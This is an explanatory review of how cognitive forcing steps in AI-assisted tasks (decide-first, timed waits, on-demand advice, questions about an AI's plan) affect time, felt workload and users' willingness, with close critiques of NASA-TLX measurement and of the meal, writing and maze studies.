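# Workload and time costs of cognitive forcing in AI-assisted tasks

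## What does cognitive forcing ask of people, and what can it cost them?

A cognitive forcing function, or forcing step, is a step in an interface that makes a person engage with a task, or with an AI system's output, before going on. The person may have to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait through a delay, or respond to a question about the AI's output. Designers add these steps because people often accept an AI's suggestion without examining it, even when it is wrong. But the steps take time and effort, and people may come to dislike a tool that keeps delaying them.

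Cognitive forcing came from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry urged emergency doctors to use such strategies against predictable errors in diagnosis. Examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which the clinician pauses. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes a version of the time-out in which the clinician also imagines a future where the current diagnosis has turned out wrong.

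Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They start from dual-process theory, which separates fast, automatic judgement from slow, deliberate judgement. On this account, people who see one AI recommendation after another form a rough opinion of how good the AI is and go by that opinion instead of weighing each recommendation. A forcing step is meant to interrupt this habit when people make a decision.

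### One meal and two kinds of mistake

Their experiment used a task that any layperson can attempt. The screen shows a photograph of a meal. The person picks the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picks a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI lists the ingredients it recognises and proposes four replacements, each with an estimate of how much carbohydrate it would save and how close the flavour is. In the plain version of the interface, all of this is on screen from the start, an arrangement known as advice-first.

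Suppose the plate holds rice, salmon and green beans. The researchers built the AI to make one kind of error. On a quarter of the meals, it fails to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommends replacing the second highest. Here it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the beans, which contain little carbohydrate. A person who follows that advice has overrelied on the AI. Underreliance would be replacing the beans even though the AI had correctly picked out the rice.

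People can also reject the AI's wrong advice and still choose wrongly. For example, the AI wrongly names the beans, and the person sees the mistake but then takes out the salmon, which is also wrong. Buçinca and colleagues count this as human error, separately from overreliance. A forcing step can therefore make people accept bad advice less often without making them right more often.

Forcing steps are meant to reduce overreliance, but the simple ones interrupt every decision because nobody knows in advance which advice is bad. Each block of the meal experiment had twelve scored meals, three of them with wrong advice. A step that interrupts all twelve decisions therefore interrupts nine where the advice is good, and there it can usually do no better than leave a right answer unchanged.

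### What each design adds

In the decide-first design, which the meal paper calls "update", the person makes both choices unaided, then sees the AI's suggestion and explanation and may revise. The main added work is an extra decision. On an advice-first screen, the person can start from the AI's answer, but here they do the whole task themselves, read the same explanation as everyone else, and compare the two answers. For a meal where the person and the AI both picked the rice, comparing takes only a glance, but if the AI picked the beans instead, the person has to work out who is right. Buçinca and colleagues expected most of the design's benefit to come from these disagreements, because people would be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.

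The wait design leaves the decision itself unchanged. The screen shows the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds, and then the suggestion and explanation appear. People have nothing to type and almost nothing extra to read, but waiting out every delay adds six and a half minutes of idle time over a block of 13 meals (twelve scored and one practice). The researchers hoped that people would use the half-minute to form their own guess and then test the advice against it, but nothing on the screen makes them do so. Someone who looks out of the window instead of studying the photograph spends the same amount of time but makes almost no effort.

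In the on-demand design, the advice stays hidden until the person clicks a button. The click itself takes little effort, but the total work depends on what the person does before it. Someone who clicks at once sees the advice first, just as they would in an advice-first design. Someone who works on the meal before clicking has more or less chosen to decide first, and someone who never clicks does all the work without help. An average time for this design combines all three cases. Buçinca and colleagues describe it as a light form of forcing, but it is debatable whether it counts as forcing at all, since one reflexive click is enough to reveal the advice.

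Questions about the AI's output suit longer work, where there is more to misjudge than a single recommendation. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied writing tasks in which the AI sets out a plan and then produces a draft that follows it. In one of the tasks the user faces 971 words of reviews of a productivity app, a six-step plan for analysing them and a 521-word draft. The forcing step comes after the user has read the plan and draft and given a first judgement of how ready they are. The researchers tried three versions:

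- *Assumptions*: the user selects a step of the plan and says what the AI must have assumed in choosing it, either by picking from a list or by typing an answer. One such answer is enough to go on.
- *WhatIf*: the user names the most critical step of the plan, then reasons about what would happen if that step failed or changed.
- *Both*: the user goes through the Assumptions question and then the WhatIf questions.

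Most of the extra work is reading and thinking. The user has to return to the plan, find a step worth questioning and make sense of the prompt. Typing is optional in the Assumptions version. The questions have no right or wrong answers, which makes them less demanding but also lets a hurried user pick any option and move on. For the meal, a question might be "What does the AI assume is on the plate?" Answering it would take a few seconds and expose the missing rice.

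People in that study's control group pressed a "Proceed" button instead of answering the added questions, but they still had to read the material, judge the draft's readiness twice and write feedback on it. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effort the questions added, but not the effort of reading and judging about 1,500 words of reviews and draft, which is probably larger.

The most demanding designs make the user rebuild part of what the AI has done. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed seven of these designs for novice programmers who ask an AI for code. Their main concern was that students would copy the code without understanding it. This differs slightly from overreliance in the strict sense, because the researchers took care to keep the AI's code correct. The seven designs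 are still useful examples of what forcing can demand.

| Technique | What the learner must do before using the code | Where most of the cost probably arises |
|---|---|---|
| Guided-Write-Over | Type over every line while explanations appear alongside | Typing |
| Solve-Code-Puzzle | Drag scrambled lines into the right order and indentation | Many small decisions |
| Verify-and-Review | Find and fix three or four errors planted in the code | Close reading, decisions |
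| Interactive-Pseudo-Code | Write the code from a plain-language outline | Typing |
| Explain-Before-Usage | Answer three to five questions about parts of the code in their own words | Reading, typing |
| Lead-and-Reveal | Choose what the program should do next; each right answer uncovers a line | Decisions |
| Trace-and-Predict | Step through the code and predict the values of variables | Close reading, mental calculation |

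Guided-Write-Over and Lead-and-Reveal may well take the same amount of time, but Guided-Write-Over mostly involves typing, while Lead-and-Reveal makes the learner work out the solution with hardly any typing. Some of these techniques also require more work from people who find the material hard. For instance, Explain-Before-Usage allows up to three attempts at each question before it displays the answer, so a struggling student may read the same passage and write about it three times.

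Anyone comparing costs across papers has to check what the forcing step was, because the literature describes it loosely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) defines forcing as withholding information or making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, which covers the meal designs reasonably well. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) says the recommendation is hidden at first while the explanatory information is available, but in the meal task the two arrived together. Kazemitabaar and colleagues write that the meal designs required people to explain why they accepted or rejected the advice, and Ghosh and colleagues write that people had to consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong. The procedure required neither; people chose from menus, waited, or clicked a button. The difference matters for costs because composing a reason takes thought and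 typing that a half-minute wait does not.

### Time, effort and willingness

Researchers often call all these burdens "friction". The word covers at least three kinds of burden, and a design can impose little of one and a lot of another.

Clock time is the simplest measure. Software can log the time from the start of a task or decision to the final answer without questioning anyone. An extra thirty seconds is trivial for one decision, but over a hundred decisions it takes 50 minutes out of a working day. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, says the added time becomes hard to justify for professionals who decide many cases a day under productivity targets, even where everybody agrees that reflection is good.

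Felt effort, or workload, is how demanding a task seems to the person doing it. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, such as the NASA-TLX, which has six ratings. The wording of the questions matters because a task can be difficult even when the system is simple. For example, spotting the carbohydrates in a photograph may be hard on a very simple screen. Buçinca and colleagues therefore asked separately whether people found the task difficult and whether the system was complex. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, so the same task may be a burden to one user and mildly interesting to another.

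Cognitive forcing can also reduce people's willingness to finish the session, do the forced step properly, or return to the tool the next day. The meal experiment asked about this with the statement "I would like to use this system frequently", and Kazemitabaar and colleagues likewise asked about willingness to use their techniques separately from workload. A low rating on a questionnaire is a fairly mild form of reluctance. de Jong describes more serious forms, in which professionals ignore a step they consider unnecessary, or an organisation buys a rival tool that gives the same advice without the delay. In the latter case, the tool may be rejected by a manager who has seen the throughput figures but has never used it or experienced the effort it takes.

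A 30-second wait takes little effort, while a hard question such as "Which ingredient is the AI most likely to have missed?" might take only ten seconds but require concentration throughout. The question looks like the better design if researchers report only time, and the wait does if they report only effort. We also can't infer much about how quick a forcing step was from a finding that it left workload unchanged.

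People's willingness to accept a forcing step need not track the time or mental effort it takes. Even a short delay can irritate people if they suspect it serves no purpose, and they may welcome a demanding question if it has just helped them catch a mistake. de Jong argues that holding back the AI's advice may help a novice who is still learning to reason through cases, while an expert who could have judged the advice directly is likely to find the same step tedious. The expert may also take it as a suggestion that they can't think for themselves, and object to it even if it takes little time or effort.

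Felt effort and time spent can also diverge over time. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond without engaging with it, much as they dismiss familiar computer warnings. Their felt effort would then fall, and the lower scores on a workload questionnaire would look like an improvement, even though people would no longer be doing the thinking the step was meant to prompt. The step could well still take much of the time it did before, and a fixed 30-second wait would take just as long.

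## How is the added mental effort measured?

Researchers usually measure mental effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. Hart and Staveland published it in 1988 to measure how hard pilots had to work in automated aircraft, and it has since spread to surgery, driving and software. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) searched the proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload. All but two used the NASA-TLX.

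### Six ratings and one score

After the task, the person rates six aspects of it from 0 to 100, in steps of five. Five scales run from low to high, but the performance scale runs from good to poor, so people who think they did well give a low number. This table shows invented ratings for one person who does one block of meals in the decide-first design and another with the 30-second wait.

| Subscale | What the person rates | Weight | Decide-first | 30-second wait |
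|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task took | 5 | 70 | 40 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 1 | 25 | 45 |
| Performance | How successful they were (0 is best) | 2 | 30 | 40 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work to do that well | 4 | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 3 | 45 | 80 |

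Raw TLX is the unweighted average of the six ratings. Both columns add up to 240, so both designs score 40. Some researchers report the sum instead, which here is 240 out of 600.

Hart and Staveland's original procedure also weights the subscales. For each of the 15 possible pairs, the person picks the subscale that mattered more to the workload of the task. The number of times they pick a subscale becomes its weight, from 0 to 5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. For decide-first, the weighted score is (5 × 70 + 0 × 5 + 1 × 25 + 2 × 30 + 4 × 65 + 3 × 45) / 15, or about 55. For the wait, the same weights give about 46. The two designs tie on raw TLX, but their weighted scores are almost ten points apart because this person gave the most weight to mental demand and effort.

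However, the weights are specific to a task, and the same person might choose different ones after a block of waiting. If frustration got a weight of 5, temporal demand 4, mental demand 3, performance 2 and effort 1, the wait would score 54 and the gap would almost disappear.

Hart and Staveland added the weights to reduce the differences between people's scores. Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Nygren, who found that the averaging alone had produced that reduction. The pairwise method also sets the weights somewhat arbitrarily. If a person's choices are consistent, their top subscale always gets a third of the weight and their bottom one gets none, however close the person considered the two. For these reasons, raw TLX is now the recommended version. But in the example, the raw score doesn't show that one 40 comes mostly from thinking and the other mostly from irritation. Anyone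 who wants to improve the forcing step needs to see the six ratings as well as their average.

### Shortened and altered versions

Many researchers change the questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues closely read a random sample of 75 of the CHI papers. In 14 of them, the researchers had changed the scales, most often to seven or ten points. In six, they compared workload on only some of the subscales, and in two they used mental demand alone. Only 16 papers reported whether the researchers had applied the weights.

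In a forcing experiment, physical demand is the obvious subscale to drop, because people who judge meals on a screen hardly move. Dropping it raises the decide-first average in the table from 40 to 47, although participants worked no harder. This does little harm within one study, where every group loses the same item, but the scores can't be compared directly with those from studies that kept all six. Dropping frustration would do more harm. The average would fall to 32 for the wait and 39 for decide-first, and the wait would look like the lighter design only because the researchers had left out frustration, its main burden.

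Shorter scales lose detail. On a 5-point scale, neighbouring answers are 25 points apart when converted to the 0–100 range of the NASA-TLX. If an added question raises someone's sense of mental demand from 50 to 60, they will probably tick the middle box both times. An average over many people can still pick up part of the change, because some of them were already close to the next box.

The shortest measure is a single question about difficulty, like the one in the meal experiment. It takes seconds to answer, which helps when people have to answer it after every block. But difficulty is a property of the task, while workload is the task's effect on the person. A photograph of a stew may be hard to judge, and someone who copies the AI's answer can truthfully call it difficult without having made any effort. Someone who worked out the answer would give the same rating. A forcing step is supposed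 to get people who would copy the answer to work it out themselves, and this question could miss that change entirely.

Even the full questionnaire varies between studies, and papers rarely report how. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that researchers draw the scales and round the ratings differently, which may bias results. Respondents can also misread the performance scale, which is reversed so that lower marks mean better performance. A person who marks 70 to mean "quite successful", when the right mark was 30, adds nearly seven points to their raw TLX score.

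### Rating the task and rating the step

The NASA-TLX questions are about the task, and the forcing step is often a small part of it. For instance, someone who rated a whole session in the writing study by Ghosh and colleagues would mostly be rating the reading.

Babaei and colleagues describe a framework by Xie and Salvendy that distinguishes peak workload, the highest effort a person reaches, from accumulated workload, the total over the session, and average workload, that total divided by the time. If someone reads for ten minutes at an effort of 50, then spends one minute on a hard question at 90, their peak rises from 50 to 90 and their accumulated workload from 500 to 590, but their average rises only from 50 to about 54. If they instead spend that extra minute waiting at an effort of 10, the peak stays at 50 and the accumulated workload rises slightly, to 510, but the average drops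 to about 46. So a forcing step can add to the total effort and still make the session less intense on average. Xie and Salvendy argue that ratings reflect some mixture of all three, but it is unclear how much each one counts.

Even waiting produces a score above zero on this questionnaire. Babaei and colleagues cite Grier's review of 237 papers, in which two groups that had done nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8.

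Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the step directly, for instance "How hard did you have to work to answer the question about the AI's assumptions?" This shows where the effort came from. But the control group can't answer because they never saw the step, and the rating leaves out the step's effects on the rest of the session. For example, the step may have made people lose track of the draft, or it may have made their final judgement easier. A good study would collect ratings for both the step and the whole session.

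Asking people to rate only one part of a session assumes that they can separate it from the rest. In an experiment by Babaei and colleagues, people did an easy or a hard memory exercise, then typed with an unfamiliar one-key keyboard, and then rated only the typing. Their raw TLX averaged 49.9 after the easy exercise and 50.6 after the hard one, so the exercise hardly affected the rating. But the ratings also didn't respond to changes in the typing itself, so this result isn't good evidence that people can separate the two.

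### How far to trust a difference

Babaei and colleagues tested a keyboard that lights up tiles of letters in turn, with the typist pressing the space bar when the right tile is lit. One group had a second per tile and the other had half a second. The faster keyboard was clearly harder to use, as people needed 11.8 scan steps per character, compared with 5.6 on the slower one. Yet their scores on the raw TLX, a workload questionnaire, averaged 48, compared with 52 for the slower keyboard, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the questionnaire may be too insensitive for this kind of work.

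One explanation they offer is that each of the 98 people used only one version of the keyboard and so couldn't know whether it was the hard one. The same applies to any forcing study in which each group sees only one design. Someone who always had to decide first can't know how the meal task would have felt with the advice on screen from the start.

Another possible explanation is that the "hard" keyboard was not much more of a burden. Both groups typed at nearly the same speed, since 5.6 steps at one second each take 5.6 seconds and 11.8 steps at half a second each take 5.9 seconds. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against the NASA-TLX than it first appears.

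Having each person try every design gives them a reference point for their ratings. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of three tasks: drafting an email, shopping on a website or questioning a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version of the task and two versions made harder in different ways. All six harder versions were rated significantly higher than the ordinary ones. On the website, hiding product names and moving information to other pages raised the average rating from 20 to 33. The questionnaire also detected a smaller increase, from 48 to 53, when the email task included an attachment with more details to sort through.

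In forcing studies, this solution can shrink the measured difference, because someone who spends a block deciding first may carry on doing so in the next block, where nothing forces them to. Varying the order spreads this carry-over evenly across the designs but doesn't remove it. People who see both designs can also guess which one the researchers expect them to find harder.

Studies in which each person sees only one design need many participants to detect a change in workload. Suppose a forcing step raises mental demand and effort by 15 points each and leaves the other four ratings unchanged, so Raw TLX rises by five points. If scores vary as much as they did in the keyboard experiment, a study needs roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Babaei and colleagues put the typical CHI study at about 20 participants. With ten in each group, the difference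 would have to be more than 20 points for the same chance of detection. A small study that finds "no significant difference in workload" therefore rules out very little, and readers need the confidence interval to see how large an increase is still consistent with the data.

A more basic objection to averaging the ratings is that they are ordinal. They put experiences in order, but the steps between them need not be equal, so moving from 60 to 65 may take more extra effort than moving from 40 to 45. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes in which ratings followed an S-shaped curve as the actual load increased. On such a curve, a score of 80 does not represent a third more work than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues recommend statistical tests that use only the order of the scores, or models built for ordinal ratings. A rank test on raw TLX, which they use in the keyboard experiment,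 helps only partly because the score is already an average of six ordinal ratings.

The six ratings tend to rise and fall together, which supports averaging them. Kuo and colleagues quote Hart's view that this shows they all measure some aspect of the same thing. The average seems good enough for saying which of two designs takes more effort, but it doesn't justify saying that one takes 20% more. Anyone who wants to weigh effort against minutes or errors would need a figure like that.

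People also give their ratings after the task, when they know or suspect how well they did, and doing badly can make a task feel more demanding. In the decide-first design, every disagreement with the AI gives people a reason to think they may have been wrong, which could account for part of a high rating. People also adjust their effort as they go. Someone tired by the added questions may skim the rest of the draft and end up giving the same effort rating as the control group.

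Some researchers instead ask participants for one quick effort rating at several points during the task. This is awkward in a forcing study because stopping to rate one's effort is also an interruption, and for the control group it might come close to being a forcing step.

### What a high score implies

Tasks that people rate as more effortful also tend to frustrate them more. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) compared average effort and frustration ratings from studies that used the NASA-TLX, covering 4,670 people and 358 tasks, from flight simulations to surgery. On average, a task that scored ten points higher on effort scored 8.5 points higher on frustration.

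The researchers expected the link to be weaker for some people and tasks, such as university graduates and tasks where people had control over how they worked. Of 15 such factors, only the continent made a significant difference. The link was present in Asia but weaker than in Europe or North America.

The evidence comes from comparing different tasks, so something else, such as a clumsy interface, could have raised both ratings. David and colleagues checked ten characteristics of the tasks and samples, and the link stayed about as strong. They also ran simulations and concluded that answering habits, such as agreeing with everything, could not have produced the link. They infer that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, but Grund, Roelle and Schmid call that conclusion premature in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*

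The narrower finding is the useful one for forcing steps. A step that makes people work harder will probably annoy them too, and even educated or experienced users may not enjoy it. But the finding is an average, and individual designs can differ. A wait may frustrate people a lot while requiring very little effort, as in the invented ratings above. People also often choose demanding activities. David and colleagues suggest that people play chess despite the effort because the game offers other rewards. For the same reason, people may welcome a forcing question that catches a mistake.

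### Putting a price on effort

Effort discounting measures mental effort through people's choices rather than their ratings. The researcher offers people a harder task or an easier one that pays less, and finds out how much pay they will give up to do the easier one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used this method in the last of their five studies, with 76 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They wanted to know what the AI's explanations were worth to people. After some mazes with explanations, each person made a series of five choices:

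1. They could solve a maze with only the AI's suggested answer and earn 100 credits, or get an explanation as well and earn 50.
2. If they chose the explanation, the pay for that option went down for the next choice. If they turned it down, its pay went up.
3. The changes got smaller each time, so that the pay closed in on the point where the person no longer cared which option they got.

For example, a person accepts the explanation at 50 credits and at 25, but refuses it at 12.5. The pay goes up to 18.75, which they also refuse, and then to about 22, which they accept. The search ends near 20, so this person will give up about 80 of the 100 credits to have the explanation.

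People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones. They gave up about 19 credits more for an explanation highlighted on the maze than for a written one, which was harder to use. The direction of both results makes sense, but the exact amounts are less certain because the paper's printed formula doesn't match the search it describes. The search is supposed to keep halving the gap, but under the formula, if a person chooses the explanation twice in a row, the pay for that option drops from 50 to 25 and then rises to 37.5. This may be a misprint.

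The price also reflects more than effort, because people earned bonuses for correct answers. An explanation that saved them no work was still worth having if it made them more likely to be right.

To price a forcing step, a researcher could offer 100 credits for a meal with the step and fewer for a meal without it. People would have to try both versions first so they could compare them. The result would be in money, which is easier to set against other costs than a TLX score is. But the price would reflect time as well as effort. The maze study paid $4 for 20 minutes, or $12 an hour, and 100 credits on the medium mazes were worth ten cents, the same as half a minute at that rate. A person who didn't mind the effort at all could therefore give up all 100 credits just to avoid a 30-second wait. The price would measure effort alone only if the two options lasted equally long.

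David and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether people's choices reliably show how unpleasant they find the effort.

### Reaction times, transcripts and simulated users

In dual-task measures, people do a small second task, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. The more the main task occupies them, the more slowly they respond. This would suit forcing steps quite well because it shows when the effort happens. For example, fast responses throughout a 30-second wait would suggest that people were not studying the photograph. However, Kuo and colleagues note that the second task adds to the workload it is supposed to measure. It may also miss some of that workload. According to one influential theory of attention, listening and reading draw on partly separate resources, so a person absorbed in a written plan might still respond quickly to a tone.

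Mental effort can also be estimated from records of the work. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) used this method to study 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o, arguing that repeated questionnaires would have disrupted the work. They broke the valuation into subtasks, mapped how the financial concepts relate to each other, and used both to score every message in the chat. One score estimates how complex the subject matter is (intrinsic load). The other estimates how much extra work comes from the way the conversation presents it, for example when the AI jumps to a different subtask (extraneous load). Extraneous load was associated with lower-quality work, and the association was about three times as strong as for intrinsic load.

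The scores are proxies for load, as Lepine and colleagues acknowledge. A muddled conversation may accompany a poor valuation for reasons unrelated to how hard the person was thinking. The concepts also come from research on learning, and Babaei and colleagues advise against equating cognitive load in that sense with mental workload. The method could show whether a forcing step that asks about the AI's plan pulls people away from what they were doing. It could not score a silent wait, which produces no text, and it would need a new map of subtasks and concepts for each new field.

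Kuo and colleagues propose forecasting the ratings before anyone does the task. They had an AI agent act as a human user, carry out the email, website and chatbot tasks, and then fill in the NASA-TLX. Its ratings correlated most strongly with the human ones on the chatbot task, at 0.834. That figure probably overstates the agent's accuracy somewhat, because the calculation treats all six subscales together. An agent can raise the correlation just by rating physical demand low, as is predictable for computer work.

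The agents correctly rated both harder versions of each task above the ordinary one, but they often disagreed with people about which of the two was worse. On the website, people found scattered information more demanding than extra constraints on what they could order, and the agents ranked them the other way round. The order was also reversed for the email task, although the difference between the human ratings was small enough to be chance. The agents rated the ordinary email task at about 10 out of 100 on average, while people rated it at 48. Kuo and colleagues suggest correcting the scale with some human ratings, which would help with the low scores but not the reversed order. They advise caution about using agents to compare two different changes to the same task. A designer choosing between a 30-second wait and a question about the AI's output is making that kind of comparison, and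 would still need to ask people.

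## Do people report a heavier workload when they are made to think?

In the two experiments that test this most directly, people who went through a forcing step did not report a heavier workload than people who didn't. Buçinca and colleagues asked people how difficult they found the meal task, and Ghosh and colleagues used most of the NASA-TLX. Both studies could easily have missed a modest increase, so neither shows that the extra thinking adds no workload.

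### What the meal experiment found

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and analysed the results of 199. Most of the people they left out had repeatedly chosen to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each person did two blocks of meals, each with a different design, and after each block rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The session took about 15 minutes.

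The three forcing designs were decide-first, wait and on-demand. The researchers compared them with two advice-first designs, one of which added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure, and with a version that had no AI. They found no significant differences among the three forcing designs or between the two advice-first designs, so the table gives one figure for forcing and one for advice-first.

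| | No AI | Advice-first | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
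| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

When the AI was wrong, people with an advice-first screen found the right ingredient 8% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random from a list of ten. People with forcing found it 27% of the time, and they accepted the AI's wrong ingredient in 48% of cases instead of 64%. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, both groups made mistakes of their own. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm from the bad advice.

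Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised the overall figure by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. People therefore probably did worse with forcing on the meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply that they found the right ingredient on about 67% of those meals with forcing and 72% without it. This estimate is rough because the researchers adjusted each average separately, but we would expect a drop like this if forcing made some people doubt good advice.

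The difficulty ratings were nearly identical, at 2.84 with forcing and 2.86 without. Of the four ratings, only complexity differed significantly between the forcing and advice-first designs, by 0.31 points. The difficulty ratings were about as precise as the complexity ratings, so the study would probably have detected a rise in difficulty of that size. It could have missed a smaller one, such as 0.2 points, which corresponds to five points on the 0–100 range of the NASA-TLX.

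Perceived difficulty didn't increase in Buçinca and colleagues' study, and none of the four statements was about frustration. But Ghosh and colleagues summarise the study as showing that forcing worked "at the cost of increased perceived difficulty and frustration". The paper itself can give a similar impression, because it labels the difficulty question "mental demand" and its abstract says that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

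### Where the tradeoff comes from

The tradeoff that Buçinca and colleagues report is based mostly on correlations between people's ratings and their performance. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who found the task more difficult picked the right ingredient more often, while people who liked or trusted the system more picked it less often. When the AI was right, people who found the task more difficult did worse.

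These correlations could arise even if forcing made nothing harder. Two people might both use an advice-first screen. One copies every suggestion, calls the task easy, and gets a meal wrong whenever the AI does. The other studies each photograph, finds this hard work, and notices that the AI has missed the rice. The person who finds the task harder performs better, although neither person saw a forcing step. Catching mistakes could also be a cause of lower trust rather than a result of it, since someone who catches the AI in a mistake has good reason to trust it less afterwards.

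So the correlations are decent evidence that careful work feels harder than copying, but they are little evidence of how much a forcing step adds to the work. The group averages are better evidence for that. On average, people liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant.

### People who enjoy thinking

Buçinca and colleagues also used four questions to measure need for cognition, which is how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and split the participants into halves with higher and lower scores. An asterisk marks a significant difference between advice-first and forcing within one half.

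| | Higher half, advice-first | Higher half, forcing | Lower half, advice-first | Lower half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 29%* | 9% | 26%* |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, AI wrong | 2% | 11%* | 3% | 6% |
| Difficulty | 2.50 | 2.70 | 3.27 | 2.96 |
| Would use frequently | 3.75 | 3.44* | 3.73 | 3.86 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 3.56* | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking, and they warn that it could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. The half who enjoy thinking more were already doing much better, removing the right ingredient from 67% of all meals, compared with 44% for the other half.

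However, both halves improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (21 and 17 points). Their gains differed only on the stricter measure, where people also had to choose the best replacement. The higher half gained nine points on this measure and the lower half gained three. Only one of these gains was significant, but that doesn't establish that they differ from each other, and with standard errors of about two points on each figure, the gap could be chance. The warning about inequality is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it here is weak.

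Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs less and rated them as significantly more complex. Ratings from the half lower in need for cognition hardly changed. The higher half may have noticed more of the AI's mistakes. They accepted its wrong ingredient 57% of the time with forcing, down from 77%, while the drop in the lower half was smaller and not significant. Or they may prefer to decide for themselves when to think. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using stricter forcing with people lower in need for cognition, who may benefit more from it and mind it less.

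Difficulty rose by 0.2 points in the higher half and fell by 0.3 in the lower half, but neither change was significant. An average change of zero can hide a small burden for some people and a small relief for others, and this study was too small to tell whether it did.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues give a better measure of workload. They divided 214 people among the three kinds of question described earlier (Assumptions, WhatIf and Both) and a control group that only pressed "Proceed". Everyone reviewed the AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, the first a short warm-up. After each task, participants rated mental demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration on five-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The researchers left out physical demand because it didn't apply.

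Average workload scores didn't differ significantly between the groups on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the rank order of scores across groups (H = 2.99, p = 0.39). The test almost certainly included the control group, although the paper describes it as a comparison across forcing designs, because an H of 2.99 gives a p-value of 0.39 only with four groups; with three it would be about 0.22. So people who answered the questions did not report significantly more workload than people who only pressed a button.

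Differences between the tasks were much larger (H = 73.21, p < 0.001). The warm-up, a 22-word text with a 45-word draft, scored lower than all the others. The product reviews also scored higher than the much shorter news summary, which had 465 words of source material and a 118-word draft.

People in the three forcing groups also rated the mental load of the forcing step itself. Assumptions got the lowest ratings, and WhatIf and Both got similar, higher ones. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that WhatIf was associated with a higher load, but the only significant difference was between Assumptions and Both. Even that difference is less certain than it looks, because the test statistic is more than ten times the largest value possible when comparing 45 people with 59. The researchers must have counted each person's five ratings as if they came from five different people, which makes chance differences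 look significant too often.

People also rated the Both version the most helpful for giving feedback on the draft. As with the chess players in the previous section, people seem able to value something they find demanding.

The researchers interviewed 12 other people, who tried Assumptions, WhatIf and the control version in turn. One called WhatIf "more mental work than I expected", and another complained that it interrupted their thinking. But a third participant said that Assumptions guided them on which path to take and made it easier to focus. A question like that adds effort at one point but may save some at another, so the workload rating for the whole task could stay the same.

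### Did the questions change anyone's judgement?

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the forcing steps reduced overreliance. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft, and the researchers used participants' written feedback to count how often they had accepted the flawed work. The Assumptions group accepted it least often and the WhatIf group most often, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. The Assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group.

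The study's tests support the abstract's claim that Assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load" only in comparison with WhatIf. They don't show that Assumptions worked better than having no forcing step, and much of the difference may have come from WhatIf making people slightly worse.

These comparisons also treat several judgements by one person as independent. A model in an appendix corrects for this and adjusts for the task and for traits such as open-mindedness. It predicts whether a person judged a draft accurately, meaning they spotted the error or recognised that there wasn't one. In the unadjusted results, Assumptions had the highest accuracy, followed by Both, the control group and WhatIf, but the model reverses this order.

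| Group | Adjusted accuracy as printed | If the figures are really error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| Control | 52% | 48% |
| WhatIf | 58% | 42% |

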